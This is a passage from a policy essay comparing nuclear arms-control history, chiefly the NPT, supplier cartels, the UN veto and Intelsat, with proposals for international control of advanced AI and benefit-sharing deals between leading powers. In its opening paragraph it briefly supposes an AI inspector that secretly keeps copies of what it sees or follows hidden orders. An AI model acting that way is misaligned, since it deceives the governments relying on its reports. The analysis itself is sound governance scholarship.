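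An AI might still be a better inspector than the human inspectors Stalin wanted to keep out. It could search a rival's laboratories, report only whether it had found a violation, and erase everything else it had seen. That would ease the conflict over inspections, which a different timetable could not have resolved in 1946. But both governments would have to believe that the AI was not secretly keeping a copy of what it saw or following secret orders. The Chinese government would find that hard to believe if the AI had been trained in American data centres, for the same reason that Skobel'tsyn expected the Authority to be American.

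## What did the Non-Proliferation Treaty trade, and would it work here?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) let the leading nuclear powers keep their bombs. The Baruch Plan, which was proposed 22 years earlier and never adopted, would eventually have required the United States to give up its own. The NPT opened for signature in July 1968, took effect in 1970, and now has 191 members. Several proposals for AI copy its terms.

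### The terms

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which first tested a bomb in 1964. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined.

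In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help any other state make them. In Article II, the other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those other members, but not the five, to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article V also offers non-nuclear states nuclear explosions for peaceful uses, at the lowest possible charge and with nothing added for research. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours this way, but the idea proved impractical and the promise turned out to be worthless. A state that accepts a share of AI's future benefits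 also risks receiving nothing of value.

Article VI is the only article that deals with the nuclear-weapon states' own arsenals. It commits every member to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspections or penalties.

Article X lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

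### Who paid whom?

The nuclear powers kept their weapons and offered other states technology and promises in return for not building their own. This was enough for most countries because building a bomb was a poor alternative. A country such as Denmark or Kenya would have had to spend a fortune on a bomb that might have made it less safe.

The earlier minimum-share calculation gives the same result for AI. With the risks in its first example, where the leader needed about half the control, a state with a 1 percent chance of winning would accept less than 1 percent of it. The treaty's success with nearly all weaker states is therefore very weak evidence of how much control the United States or China would require.

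The non-nuclear states had one good way to pressure the nuclear states. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority vote, whether to extend the treaty forever or for a fixed period. The majority could have granted five years at a time and made each extension depend on progress toward disarmament. Instead, members extended the treaty indefinitely in May 1995. The non-nuclear states also can't rewrite Article VI on their own, because Article VIII gives each of the five nuclear states a veto on amendments.

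The 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely matters for a chartered AI because Rost's definition requires humans to renew the AI's mandate periodically. Weaker members that voted to make the mandate permanent would give up much of their influence over the stronger ones.

### Did civilian help keep states from building bombs?

The United States began sharing nuclear technology well before the NPT. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The IAEA followed in 1957, and the United States supplied research reactors and trained foreign scientists. According to *The US Role in Global Nuclear Energy Market*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the United States has long made such cooperation conditional on safety and non-proliferation standards.

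But a scientist who learns to run a reactor also learns things that are useful for making a bomb. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) compares countries' civilian nuclear agreements with their weapons programmes and reports that even apparently innocuous help, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors, made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them. It concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, for example, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

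It's hard to know how much of this pattern the help itself caused. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* examined more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000 and found very little sign that suppliers acted to prevent proliferation; they were mostly pursuing their own strategic interests. These included improving relations with allies, limiting adversaries' influence and getting better access to oil, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance*. If suppliers favoured friends in dangerous regions, the countries that got the most help may also have had the most reason to want a bomb.

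Those motives also mean that suppliers did not give nuclear aid simply in exchange for a promise to forgo nuclear weapons. The United States helped Iran from 1957 to 1979, the Soviet Union helped Libya, and France, Italy and Brazil sold nuclear technology to Iraq. Another danger is that the recipient's government may change. The Iranian government that received American help fell in the 1979 revolution, and its successor kept the reactor and many of the scientists.

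Four critics replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had linked proliferation in his own research to "sensitive" assistance, such as help with enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found a similar link in the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. Countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that make and reprocess reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. The IAEA also helps countries treat cancer and control crop pests, but that help is much less useful for making a bomb.

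Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) challenges the view that nuclear power spreads nuclear weapons. It finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons than countries without them. Among countries that did seek weapons, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that two political effects offset this. A country with reactors attracts spies and inspectors, because it buys from foreign companies and has facilities that are easy to watch. It also has more to lose from sanctions if it depends on foreign fuel or equipment. Miller calls his evidence for these effects preliminary. So few countries have tried to build a bomb that even a real effect of energy programmes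 might not be statistically significant.

Whether civilian nuclear help leads a country to build a bomb can depend on how likely the project is to be discovered. Suppose a bomb is worth 10 to a country and would cost it 12, so it doesn't build one. Civilian help cuts the cost to 8, so a bomb would now bring a gain of 2. But if other states discover the project, they will cut off fuel and trade worth 5. With a 60 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is 3, and the country still doesn't build the bomb. With a 20 percent chance, the expected loss is only 1, and it does. In this example, the help leads the country to build a bomb whenever the chance of discovery is below 40 percent.

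### Did the treaty work?

The NPT might have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons even if help with civilian nuclear technology didn't. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. There are nine today, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the treaty, and countries that didn't want nuclear weapons had little reason not to sign.

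Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to deal with that problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They used the other treaties each country had joined to estimate its general willingness to make treaty commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty made a difference, although a country's record on other treaties is an imperfect guide to how much it wants a bomb.

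Their result also doesn't show why the treaty worked. Members accepted inspections and received technology at the same time, and many relied on a superpower for protection. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, attributes West Germany's decision to stay non-nuclear to American pressure, which Washington could back by threatening to withdraw military support. In the 1970s, the United States also pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium.

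Such pressure would not work on a leading AI power. West Germany gave way because it depended on the United States for its defence. Neither the United States nor China depends on another country for its defence, though other countries could threaten to withhold chips or chip-making machines.

### Have the leaders kept their side?

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The United States and Russia still hold about 90 percent of them, and made most of their cuts through deals with each other. The last treaty limiting their arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. None of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five nuclear states has disarmed, and some nuclear-armed states are now expanding their stockpiles.

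NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, as the previous two had. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says the main reason was the conflict over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

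The breakdown itself is therefore weak evidence about Article VI. Even a generous offer on disarmament might not have saved the conference.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the most significant changes to the draft were in the section on disarmament. Early versions called for a successor to New START and mentioned a halt to producing bomb material. They also said that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean the five could keep their weapons indefinitely. The final version omitted all of this, along with a reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, a principle Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024.

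Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their weapons, even while quarrelling in public. The United States accused China of conducting a banned nuclear test in 2020, and China accused an unnamed country, clearly the United States, of exaggerating threats to justify spending trillions on its own arsenal. The United States also tried to delete support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, but failed because most other members wanted to keep it.

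China also refused the arms talks that Washington proposed. Its chief disarmament official, Sun Xiaobo, said the United States was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities", as the country with the largest arsenal, onto others. If the United States has the most capable AI models, Beijing could likewise argue that American companies should stop first.

After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the treaty's five nuclear states were wrong to assume that others would keep their promises if the five neglected their Article VI duty to pursue disarmament. So far, though, nearly all the others have kept them. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* says states increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate, when each was supposed to support the others. This suits the nuclear states, because they benefit from other states' restraint whether or not they disarm.

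Designers should therefore be wary of a plan in which other countries stop building advanced AI now and the leading powers promise to cede control to the chartered AI later. Once the other countries had stopped, the leading powers would have less reason to keep that promise.

### Copying the treaty for AI

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared his strategy for AI to Atoms for Peace. He wanted a coalition of democracies to take a clear lead in AI, partly by restricting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped its adversaries would eventually find it better to accept those benefits and stop competing.

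Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) has similar elements. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and together deny chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. The leading powers would take on slightly more than they do under the NPT, since they would also have to regulate their own companies. But each government would still write and enforce its own rules.

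Hatz also describes "NPT+", a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) that would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and a system for sharing benefits. Hatz notes that such arrangements, which rely on a club of technologically advanced states, risk deepening the division between states that have the technology and those that don't. Critics have long made the same objection to the nuclear treaty.

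Amodei's plan would require more of China than the NPT did. The treaty let China and the Soviet Union keep their bombs and required only states without bombs not to build them. Amodei's coalition would ask China to stop competing while it still had a serious chance of catching up. China would want far more in return than Denmark did for agreeing not to build a bomb.

The table sets the treaty beside a close copy of it for AI and a chartered AI.

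| | NPT | Close copy for AI | Chartered AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hold back | States without bombs | States without the best models | Every member |
| Whom inspectors check | States without bombs | States without the best models | Every member |
| What others receive | Civilian nuclear technology | Access to chips or models | Whatever the charter provides |
| What leaders give up | The right to share bombs, and a promise to negotiate | The right to share the best models, and perhaps a similar promise | The final say over their own training runs |

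An AI version of the treaty would also need a dividing line like the original's cutoff date of 1 January 1967. The line was easy to draw for nuclear weapons, since a state has either exploded one or it hasn't. For AI, most drafts use the amount of computing used to train a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Any such limit would need to fall over time, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. Two researchers they cite suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. As the limit fell, it would restrict companies and universities that had never tried to compete with the leaders.

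Some of the drafts in that review would require much more of the leaders. Tolga Bilge's draft would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil's would do the same above 10²⁴. Both are closer to the 1946 plan for international ownership of dangerous atomic plants than to the NPT.

The research on nuclear aid suggests that what the leading AI powers offer in return would matter a great deal. A finished medical or teaching system would be safer to share than the chips and skills needed to train a frontier model, just as cancer treatment is safer to share than plutonium extraction. Internet access to a model in an American data centre would be safer still, because the United States could cut off a country that cheated, whereas it could not take back a model the country had downloaded. But a state that gave up its own AI programme might not want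 to depend on a model that Washington could switch off during an unrelated dispute.

Miller's first safeguard, the greater chance of discovery, may also be weaker for AI. Hatz cites research noting that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. If inspectors often missed secret training runs, sharing chips could increase the number of states in the race.

### Could rivals work together to keep others out?

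The NPT may have depended more on the leading powers' willingness to work together than on what they gave up. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the treaty succeeded because the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep other states from getting the bomb. In this account, the two powers acted somewhat like companies in a cartel, using rewards and threats to make others accept the arrangement.

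The history fits this account well. In August 1967, at the height of the Vietnam War, the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of the treaty. The United States had already abandoned a plan for a nuclear-armed fleet jointly controlled by NATO members, which Moscow feared would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. In 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa. Moscow told Washington, and pressure from Western governments helped stop the test.

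This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a chartered AI. The United States and China don't have to trust each other, or agree about Taiwan, to see that both would be worse off if a dozen other states or a terrorist group could build superintelligence. They could begin by jointly keeping it from everyone else, and the inspection body they needed for that could grow into a stronger institution.

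But the two governments don't yet seem to see the danger the same way. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see the benefits of collective restraint.

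Current policy also conflicts with an AI version of Article I, which would forbid companies from releasing open models above some level of capability. Chinese companies release many of the best open models, so China would lose a popular way of winning users and influence abroad, while American companies that sell access to closed models could carry on much as before. Chinese negotiators would probably want something in return, such as looser controls on chips.

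Even a successful cartel could make the leaders less willing to accept a chartered AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, removing one of three hostile teams cuts the risk of disaster from 53 to 42 percent. If the teams are equally likely to win and the chartered AI carries a 5 percent risk, the minimum-share formula implies that each of three teams would want at least about 16 percent of the control, and each of two would want at least about 31 percent. A deal would still be possible, but racing would be safer and more rewarding for the two remaining teams than it was when there were three.

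The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually limit their own weapons too. On the day the NPT opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the two countries had agreed to hold talks on limiting their missiles, and they signed their first agreements in 1972. A US–China agreement to keep advanced AI from others might similarly lead the two countries to limit their own training runs.

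But those nuclear agreements placed no authority above the two governments. Each side checked the other's missiles with its own satellites and could withdraw, as the United States did in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. Since 1968, neither Washington nor Moscow has let an outside authority decide how many warheads it may keep.

The United States and China might more readily create an AI inspector with authority over every country but themselves. It could search other countries for secret training runs, and the two founders would give up very little. To turn it into a chartered AI, they would have to extend its authority to their own laboratories. If they had also given themselves a veto over amendments, as the five nuclear states did in Article VIII of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, no other member could force them to extend it.

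## What could be paid for a leader's consent?

If nobody can force the United States or China to put its laboratories under a chartered AI, other states might still pay it to agree. But most writing on payments in AI governance is about what a leading power should give other states so that they accept its lead, much as nuclear suppliers offered reactors and training to countries without nuclear weapons. Paying a leading power to give up control of its laboratories would cost far more.

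### Payments to the states behind

People often defend benefit-sharing as fair because everyone bears some of the risk from AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that many international agreements are also deals. Its example is the Nagoya Protocol, which it describes, crudely, as a payment for genetic resources. In an AI deal, most countries would be selling a promise not to build or steal dangerous systems.

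*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things a leader could share. The first is what developers need to build AI, such as chips, data and training methods. The second is access to finished systems, for instance through subsidies. In January 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. The third is money, through foreign aid or a global fund. Recipients may prefer money because they can spend it on anything, though they could then use it to buy chips for building AI.

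Such payments can discourage racing by making defeat less damaging. Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of winning, and its withdrawal would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 5 percent. By the minimum-share formula, it should drop out if it is offered more than about 8.4 percent of the gains and trusts the leader to keep its promise. But Dennis and colleagues warn that offering technology as payment can backfire, because a state that catches up a little may decide it can win.

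Proposals for joint projects also mostly offer benefits to followers. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) promises benefits and some influence to states that the race would otherwise sideline. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a collaborative that would bring AI to people whom developers now serve badly. Dennis and colleagues do briefly consider benefits for a serious competitor, suggesting that if the United States became extremely dominant, it might share some with rival states to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. But China would then be receiving benefits for accepting defeat, and the United States would keep control.

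### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that companies make the payments. A company would promise to donate part of any gigantic profits from AI for the benefit of humanity, and would sign before it had a serious prospect of earning them. The rates would rise in brackets, like those of an income tax, with each bracket set as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The table applies the proposed rates to the paper's example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion.

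| Slice of profit | Share of world product | Rate | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| $268 billion to $2.68 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| $2.68 trillion to $26.8 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above $26.8 trillion | Over 10% | 50% | Nothing |

The company would owe about $488 billion a year, just under a tenth of its profit. Yet the promise costs the company little when it signs, because it will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million, assuming a 1 percent chance of such profits and discounting future payments at 10 percent a year. That is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

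The same promise would cost a likely winner much more. With a 60 percent chance of success, the expected cost rises to about $39 billion. Promises of this kind are easiest to get from parties that don't yet know who will win, and Trump already says that the United States is well ahead.

Companies might also avoid the clause through loopholes or clever accounting, a danger O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. They also consider the objection that governments should simply tax the windfall, and reply that tax revenue usually stays at home, whereas the clause could send money abroad. But they would let the clause excuse a company whose combined taxes and donations had become too high, so a government that wanted to keep the money at home could tax the company first.

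OpenAI started with a similar arrangement, capping its investors' returns and promising anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. Dennis and colleagues reported that by early 2025 it was planning to drop the cap to attract investors. They knew of no other company in the AI supply chain required by its structure to give away profits above a threshold.

### What could others offer a leader?

A side-payment lowers the minimum share of control a leader will accept, but by much less if the leader could get the same thing by winning. The leader with a 60 percent chance of winning wanted about 50.5 percent of the control. Suppose the other states offer to settle a dispute in its favour, and it values the settlement at 5 percent of full control. If it can get the settlement only by signing, its minimum share falls to 45.5 percent. If it would also get the settlement by winning, its minimum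 falls only to about 48 percent.

The offer has even less effect on a leader who is confident of winning. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would want about 76 percent of the control without the settlement and 75 percent with it. The difference is small because this leader already expects to get what the settlement offers.

Money is the simplest thing to offer. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, although some of this pays for ordinary cloud computing. In Forethought's plan for a joint project, members would invest in proportion to their shares. The other founding countries would together hold 15 percent, and later investors could buy another 23 percent. If the project also cost $725 billion a year, these partners would contribute about $275 billion of it.

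That would be an enormous sum for the partners to raise, but it would save the American government very little, because private companies already pay the bill. Cost-sharing would matter more if the companies ran short of money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and thinks it could be politically difficult to put that much into a single project. Even then, a state that expected to gain a decisive advantage would care about the money only if it needed help to get there. Once it had the advantage, even $725 billion a year would be well under 1 percent of the world economy that O'Keefe and colleagues assume for 2060.

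Access to foreign markets has the same weakness. Countries other than the United States produce about 74 percent of the world's output, so American companies would lose a great deal if those countries banned their AI products. China could also offer a new market, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all officially unavailable there in January 2025. Market access is valuable as long as companies need sales to pay for their next models. But a country with a decisive advantage could sell things that nobody else knew how to make, and few customers would keep up a boycott for long.

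Forethought also suggests that partners could guarantee the United States priority access to advanced chips and let their scientists join the project. These offers would appeal strongly to a state that wanted to go faster, but less to one about to let a chartered AI decide which of its training runs can go ahead. Foreign scientists will also become much less valuable to a leader if AI takes over AI research.

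The obvious thing to offer China would be better American chips. Unlike a promise of future income, chips are useful at once, and China could keep them if the deal collapsed. Washington would hesitate for the same reasons, since the chips could lead China to demand more control before it had given anything up. In the earlier example, a follower with a 40 percent chance of winning wanted about 34 percent of the control. If the chips first raised its chance to 50 percent, it would want 42 percent.

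Beijing might not regard the chips as a payment. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leader could restrict trade in a technology that the market would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Chinese officials would probably see an offer to end the chip controls this way.

Settling other disputes could be worth more to either government than anything connected with AI. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of its proposed founding members, despite Taiwan's importance in making chips, partly to make China more willing to join. Bigger concessions over Taiwan might interest Beijing more than a percentage of future income would, but they would harm the people of Taiwan, and the United States might lose its main source of chips. China could offer reliable supplies of rare earths in return. A government that felt sure of winning would expect to settle all these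 disputes on its own terms in a few years, but a less confident one might take the certain gain, especially if the dispute could lead to war in the meantime.

Other states can also offer to treat the leader's position as legitimate. This has some practical value before the race is over, because states that accept an arrangement have less reason to sabotage it. After a decisive victory, the leader could make other states obey without their approval. Some leaders would still want that approval, and a president might like to be remembered for ending the AI race. It would be unwise to rely on this, but other states would give up little by offering it.

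Finally, other states could promise not to harm the leader. Forethought's list of threats includes withholding chip-making machines, closing markets, banning citizens from working on American AI, and attacking data centres. Forethought argues that such threats might not need to be very credible to bring the United States into its project, because the United States would keep most of the control. A chartered AI would take away much more control, so the same threats would have to be far more credible.

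All of these offers become less attractive relative to AI's future gains as those gains grow. A fixed percentage of the gains would grow with them, even if superintelligence made the world a hundred times richer. A leader certain of winning everything would still refuse, unless it feared catastrophe, but a share of the gains could tempt one that was only fairly confident. To use such a share as payment, the other states have to separate the right to income from the right to decide.

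### Shares without control

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) shows how a company could make that separation. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI under the rules of their home country, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom considers today's arrangements a rough approximation of this model, since anyone with a brokerage account can already own part of Alphabet or Meta.

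In one version, every share earns the same profit, but some carry one vote and others carry ten or a thousand. If one-vote shares made up 90 percent of a company and thousand-vote shares the rest, the owners of the one-vote shares would collect 90 percent of the dividends but cast less than 1 percent of the votes. Anyone might be able to buy the one-vote shares, while only citizens of countries that accepted common rules on responsible AI could buy the shares with more votes. Bostrom suggests limiting any single country to perhaps 20 percent of the company.

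The United States could adopt this model without ceding control to anyone. Foreign investors would help pay for its companies' work in return for a stake in American success. Congress could still ban a product or halt development. The government would give up only certain ways of taking the profits, by promising not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes or force foreign investors to sell.

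A stake in the company could make China less desperate. In an earlier example, bombing the leader's data centres was worth 0.1 to a follower with a 10 percent chance of winning, slightly more than the 0.08 it could expect from racing on. Shares worth 5 percent of full control if the leader won would raise the value of racing on to about 0.116. Attacking would still be worth 0.1, because the leader would surely cancel the shares of a country that had bombed it, so a modest shareholding would be enough to prevent the attack.

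That result depends on China caring about dividends as well as safety. Chinese shareholders could not stop the US government from using the company's AI to design weapons, or from refusing to sell its best systems abroad. Bostrom expects that rivals might therefore keep their own AI projects even if they had invested heavily in the company and were reasonably confident that Washington would respect their property. He thinks shares might reduce the urgency or size of those projects, and might persuade rivals to step back if racing began to look extremely dangerous.

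He also hopes that elites in rival countries would invest personally, which would give them a reason to keep the peace. But the Chinese government might regard an official with a fortune in American AI shares as a security risk. It could forbid such investments, or punish the investors whenever relations got worse.

Ownership without control thus eases the fear of being left poor more than the fear of being conquered. A leading power would face the same problem if it accepted a large income in exchange for putting its training runs under a chartered AI. It could be sure of prosperity only if it also trusted the new authority to keep it safe.

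### Half of everything

If other states promised the United States half of all the gains from advanced AI, Americans would receive about 12 times the world average per head, because the country has about 4 percent of the world's population. People elsewhere would receive about half the world average, so the average American would get roughly 23 times as much as the average person elsewhere.

The world is already unequal, but less so than this. According to Bostrom, the United States has 4.2 percent of the world's people and produces 26 percent of its output, so its output per person is about six times the world average and eight times the average for the rest of the world.

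Other countries could still become much richer under such a deal. If AI made the world economy ten times as large and the United States took half the increase, the American economy would grow to about 18 times its present size and the rest of the world's to about seven times.

Whether other states would accept half of the gains depends on what they would expect to receive without a deal. If the winner of the race would keep nearly everything, half is a generous offer. But if the gains would spread through trade in the same proportions as today's output, the rest of the world would receive 74 percent of them without a deal, and by accepting half it would give up about a third of that share.

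*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread passively through markets from those that somebody shares deliberately. There is some evidence that markets could spread much of the benefit. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Llama 2, a free model from Meta, and that the price of using leading models has fallen. Countries that expect this to continue will see little reason to pay a leader for benefits they would get anyway. They might still pay for safety, but they would pay less if they thought the danger was small.

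China would also want its share. If the two leaders split income the way control is split in the first minimum-share example, the United States would take about half and China about a third. The remaining 16 percent would go to the nearly four-fifths of humanity who live elsewhere, giving them about a fifth of the world average per person. Countries such as India and Nigeria would be unlikely to sign that treaty willingly.

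The leaders might accept less, since income is more likely than power to have diminishing returns. Under the square-root calculation, the two leaders would need only about 26 and 11 percent. The rest of the world would keep 63 percent, or about 80 percent of the world average per person. This split would be much easier to defend, but the calculation assumes that the two governments care about wealth and not about being wealthier than each other.

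Bostrom gives an extreme example of diminishing returns. If AI opened up the resources of space, someone who owned ten solar systems could satisfy almost any personal need as well as someone who owned 1,000 galaxies. He also recognizes that this may not reassure anyone before superintelligence arrives, because people and states often care about their rank. A government worried about next year may also be less persuaded by the promise of a future galaxy than by shares it can watch rise in value.

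The other states would also have to agree on how to divide their part. Forethought's plan reserves 10 percent of the shares in the project for countries in good standing, with half distributed equally among them and half according to population. India would receive the same amount as Tuvalu from the equal half, despite its far larger population. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether to divide benefits by country or by person, and whether the poorest countries should get more.

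### Would the payments last?

The gains from superintelligence don't exist yet, so other states can't hand them over when the leader signs. They could offer assets they already own, such as shares in ASML or in Taiwan's chip maker TSMC. But nobody could raise half of the future world economy this way, so most of the payment would have to come later.

By then, both sides would have reasons to reopen the bargain. If the United States had shut down its frontier programme, the others might ask why Americans should keep receiving 23 times as much as everyone else. The United States could ask for more if it had kept the ability to restart quickly. Forethought's draft treaty would have members replace its interim terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. They would then be renegotiating how to divide the gains at about the time everyone learned how large those gains were.

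Governments have a poor record of keeping much smaller promises to foreigners. The UN's target for foreign aid is 0.7 percent of a rich country's national income, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it in 2023. Aid is an imperfect comparison, because poor countries can do little to a donor that stops paying, while a former leading power might still have a large army and many chips. Still, the aid record suggests that a leader should not rely on foreign parliaments to vote for its money every year.

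A chartered AI could avoid those votes by collecting the income from its own services and paying each member automatically. But the members could still override the AI together, and many of them would want to cut the American share, while only the United States would want to keep it. The United States would therefore probably demand a veto over any change to the payments, which would let it keep some of the control that the other states were paying it to give up.

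## How much control would a leader insist on keeping?

A leading power that demanded a veto over changes to its payments would probably demand other vetoes. In the earlier examples, control was a single quantity, and the leader needed about half of it. In a real treaty, states divide control through voting rules, vetoes, subjects they keep under their own control, powers to override decisions and rights to leave. Powerful states have bargained over all of these.

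### The veto, the satellites and the seabed

The great powers insisted on a veto as a condition of joining the United Nations in 1945. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council cannot impose sanctions or authorise force if any one of the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France or China votes against it. Smaller states objected at the founding conference in San Francisco. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, replied that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy. The smaller states gave way, and the US Senate, which had kept the country out of the League of Nations, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

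The five powers were willing to be criticised but not compelled. Stalin had wanted a veto even over the discussion of a dispute, and he dropped that demand in June 1945. But the Council has never been able to act against any of the five. In 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. The five can also veto amendments to the Charter, so other members can't take the veto away. If the United States wanted the same terms from a chartered AI, it would want the power to cancel any ruling against itself, and a system that allowed this would no longer fit the definition.

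The United States accepted much less protection in Intelsat, founded in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their use of the system, so the United States started with just over 60 percent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how US allies still had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the American votes plus 8.5 percent were enough for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them.

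These first terms guaranteed that the American share would never fall below 50.5 percent, but the United States had promised to renegotiate them. From 1973 a new agreement capped its share at 40 percent. American negotiators had expected to lose influence later, and accepted this in return for a quick agreement and control over the early choices, above all which kind of satellite to use. They wanted one that could serve poor countries cheaply, because the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence there.

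Intelsat is the best precedent for a leading power letting its votes fall below half, but much less was at stake than with AI. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it needed other countries' permission for ground stations, and imposing a network on them would have spoiled the propaganda victory it wanted. The American armed forces kept their own satellites outside the system. Intelsat also did not include the Soviet Union, which launched a rival network in 1971, so it shows what a leader will grant its allies, not its main competitor.

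The timing of the 1964 satellite agreement might not suit AI either. The United States and its allies expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States took most of its control early and its allies were content to wait. A government that expects AI to widen its lead would rather share control at first and renegotiate once it was stronger, but its partners would be foolish to agree to that.

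The United States has refused to share control of deep-sea mining even after other states rewrote the rules to suit it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set up an International Seabed Authority to license mining beneath the high seas. President Reagan refused to sign, partly because mining companies would have to transfer technology to the Authority's own mining enterprise, and because other states could eventually amend the mining rules without American consent.

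A 1994 agreement removed both provisions. It also reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the world's largest economy and let a majority of the council's four big mineral consumers block a decision. President Clinton signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it.

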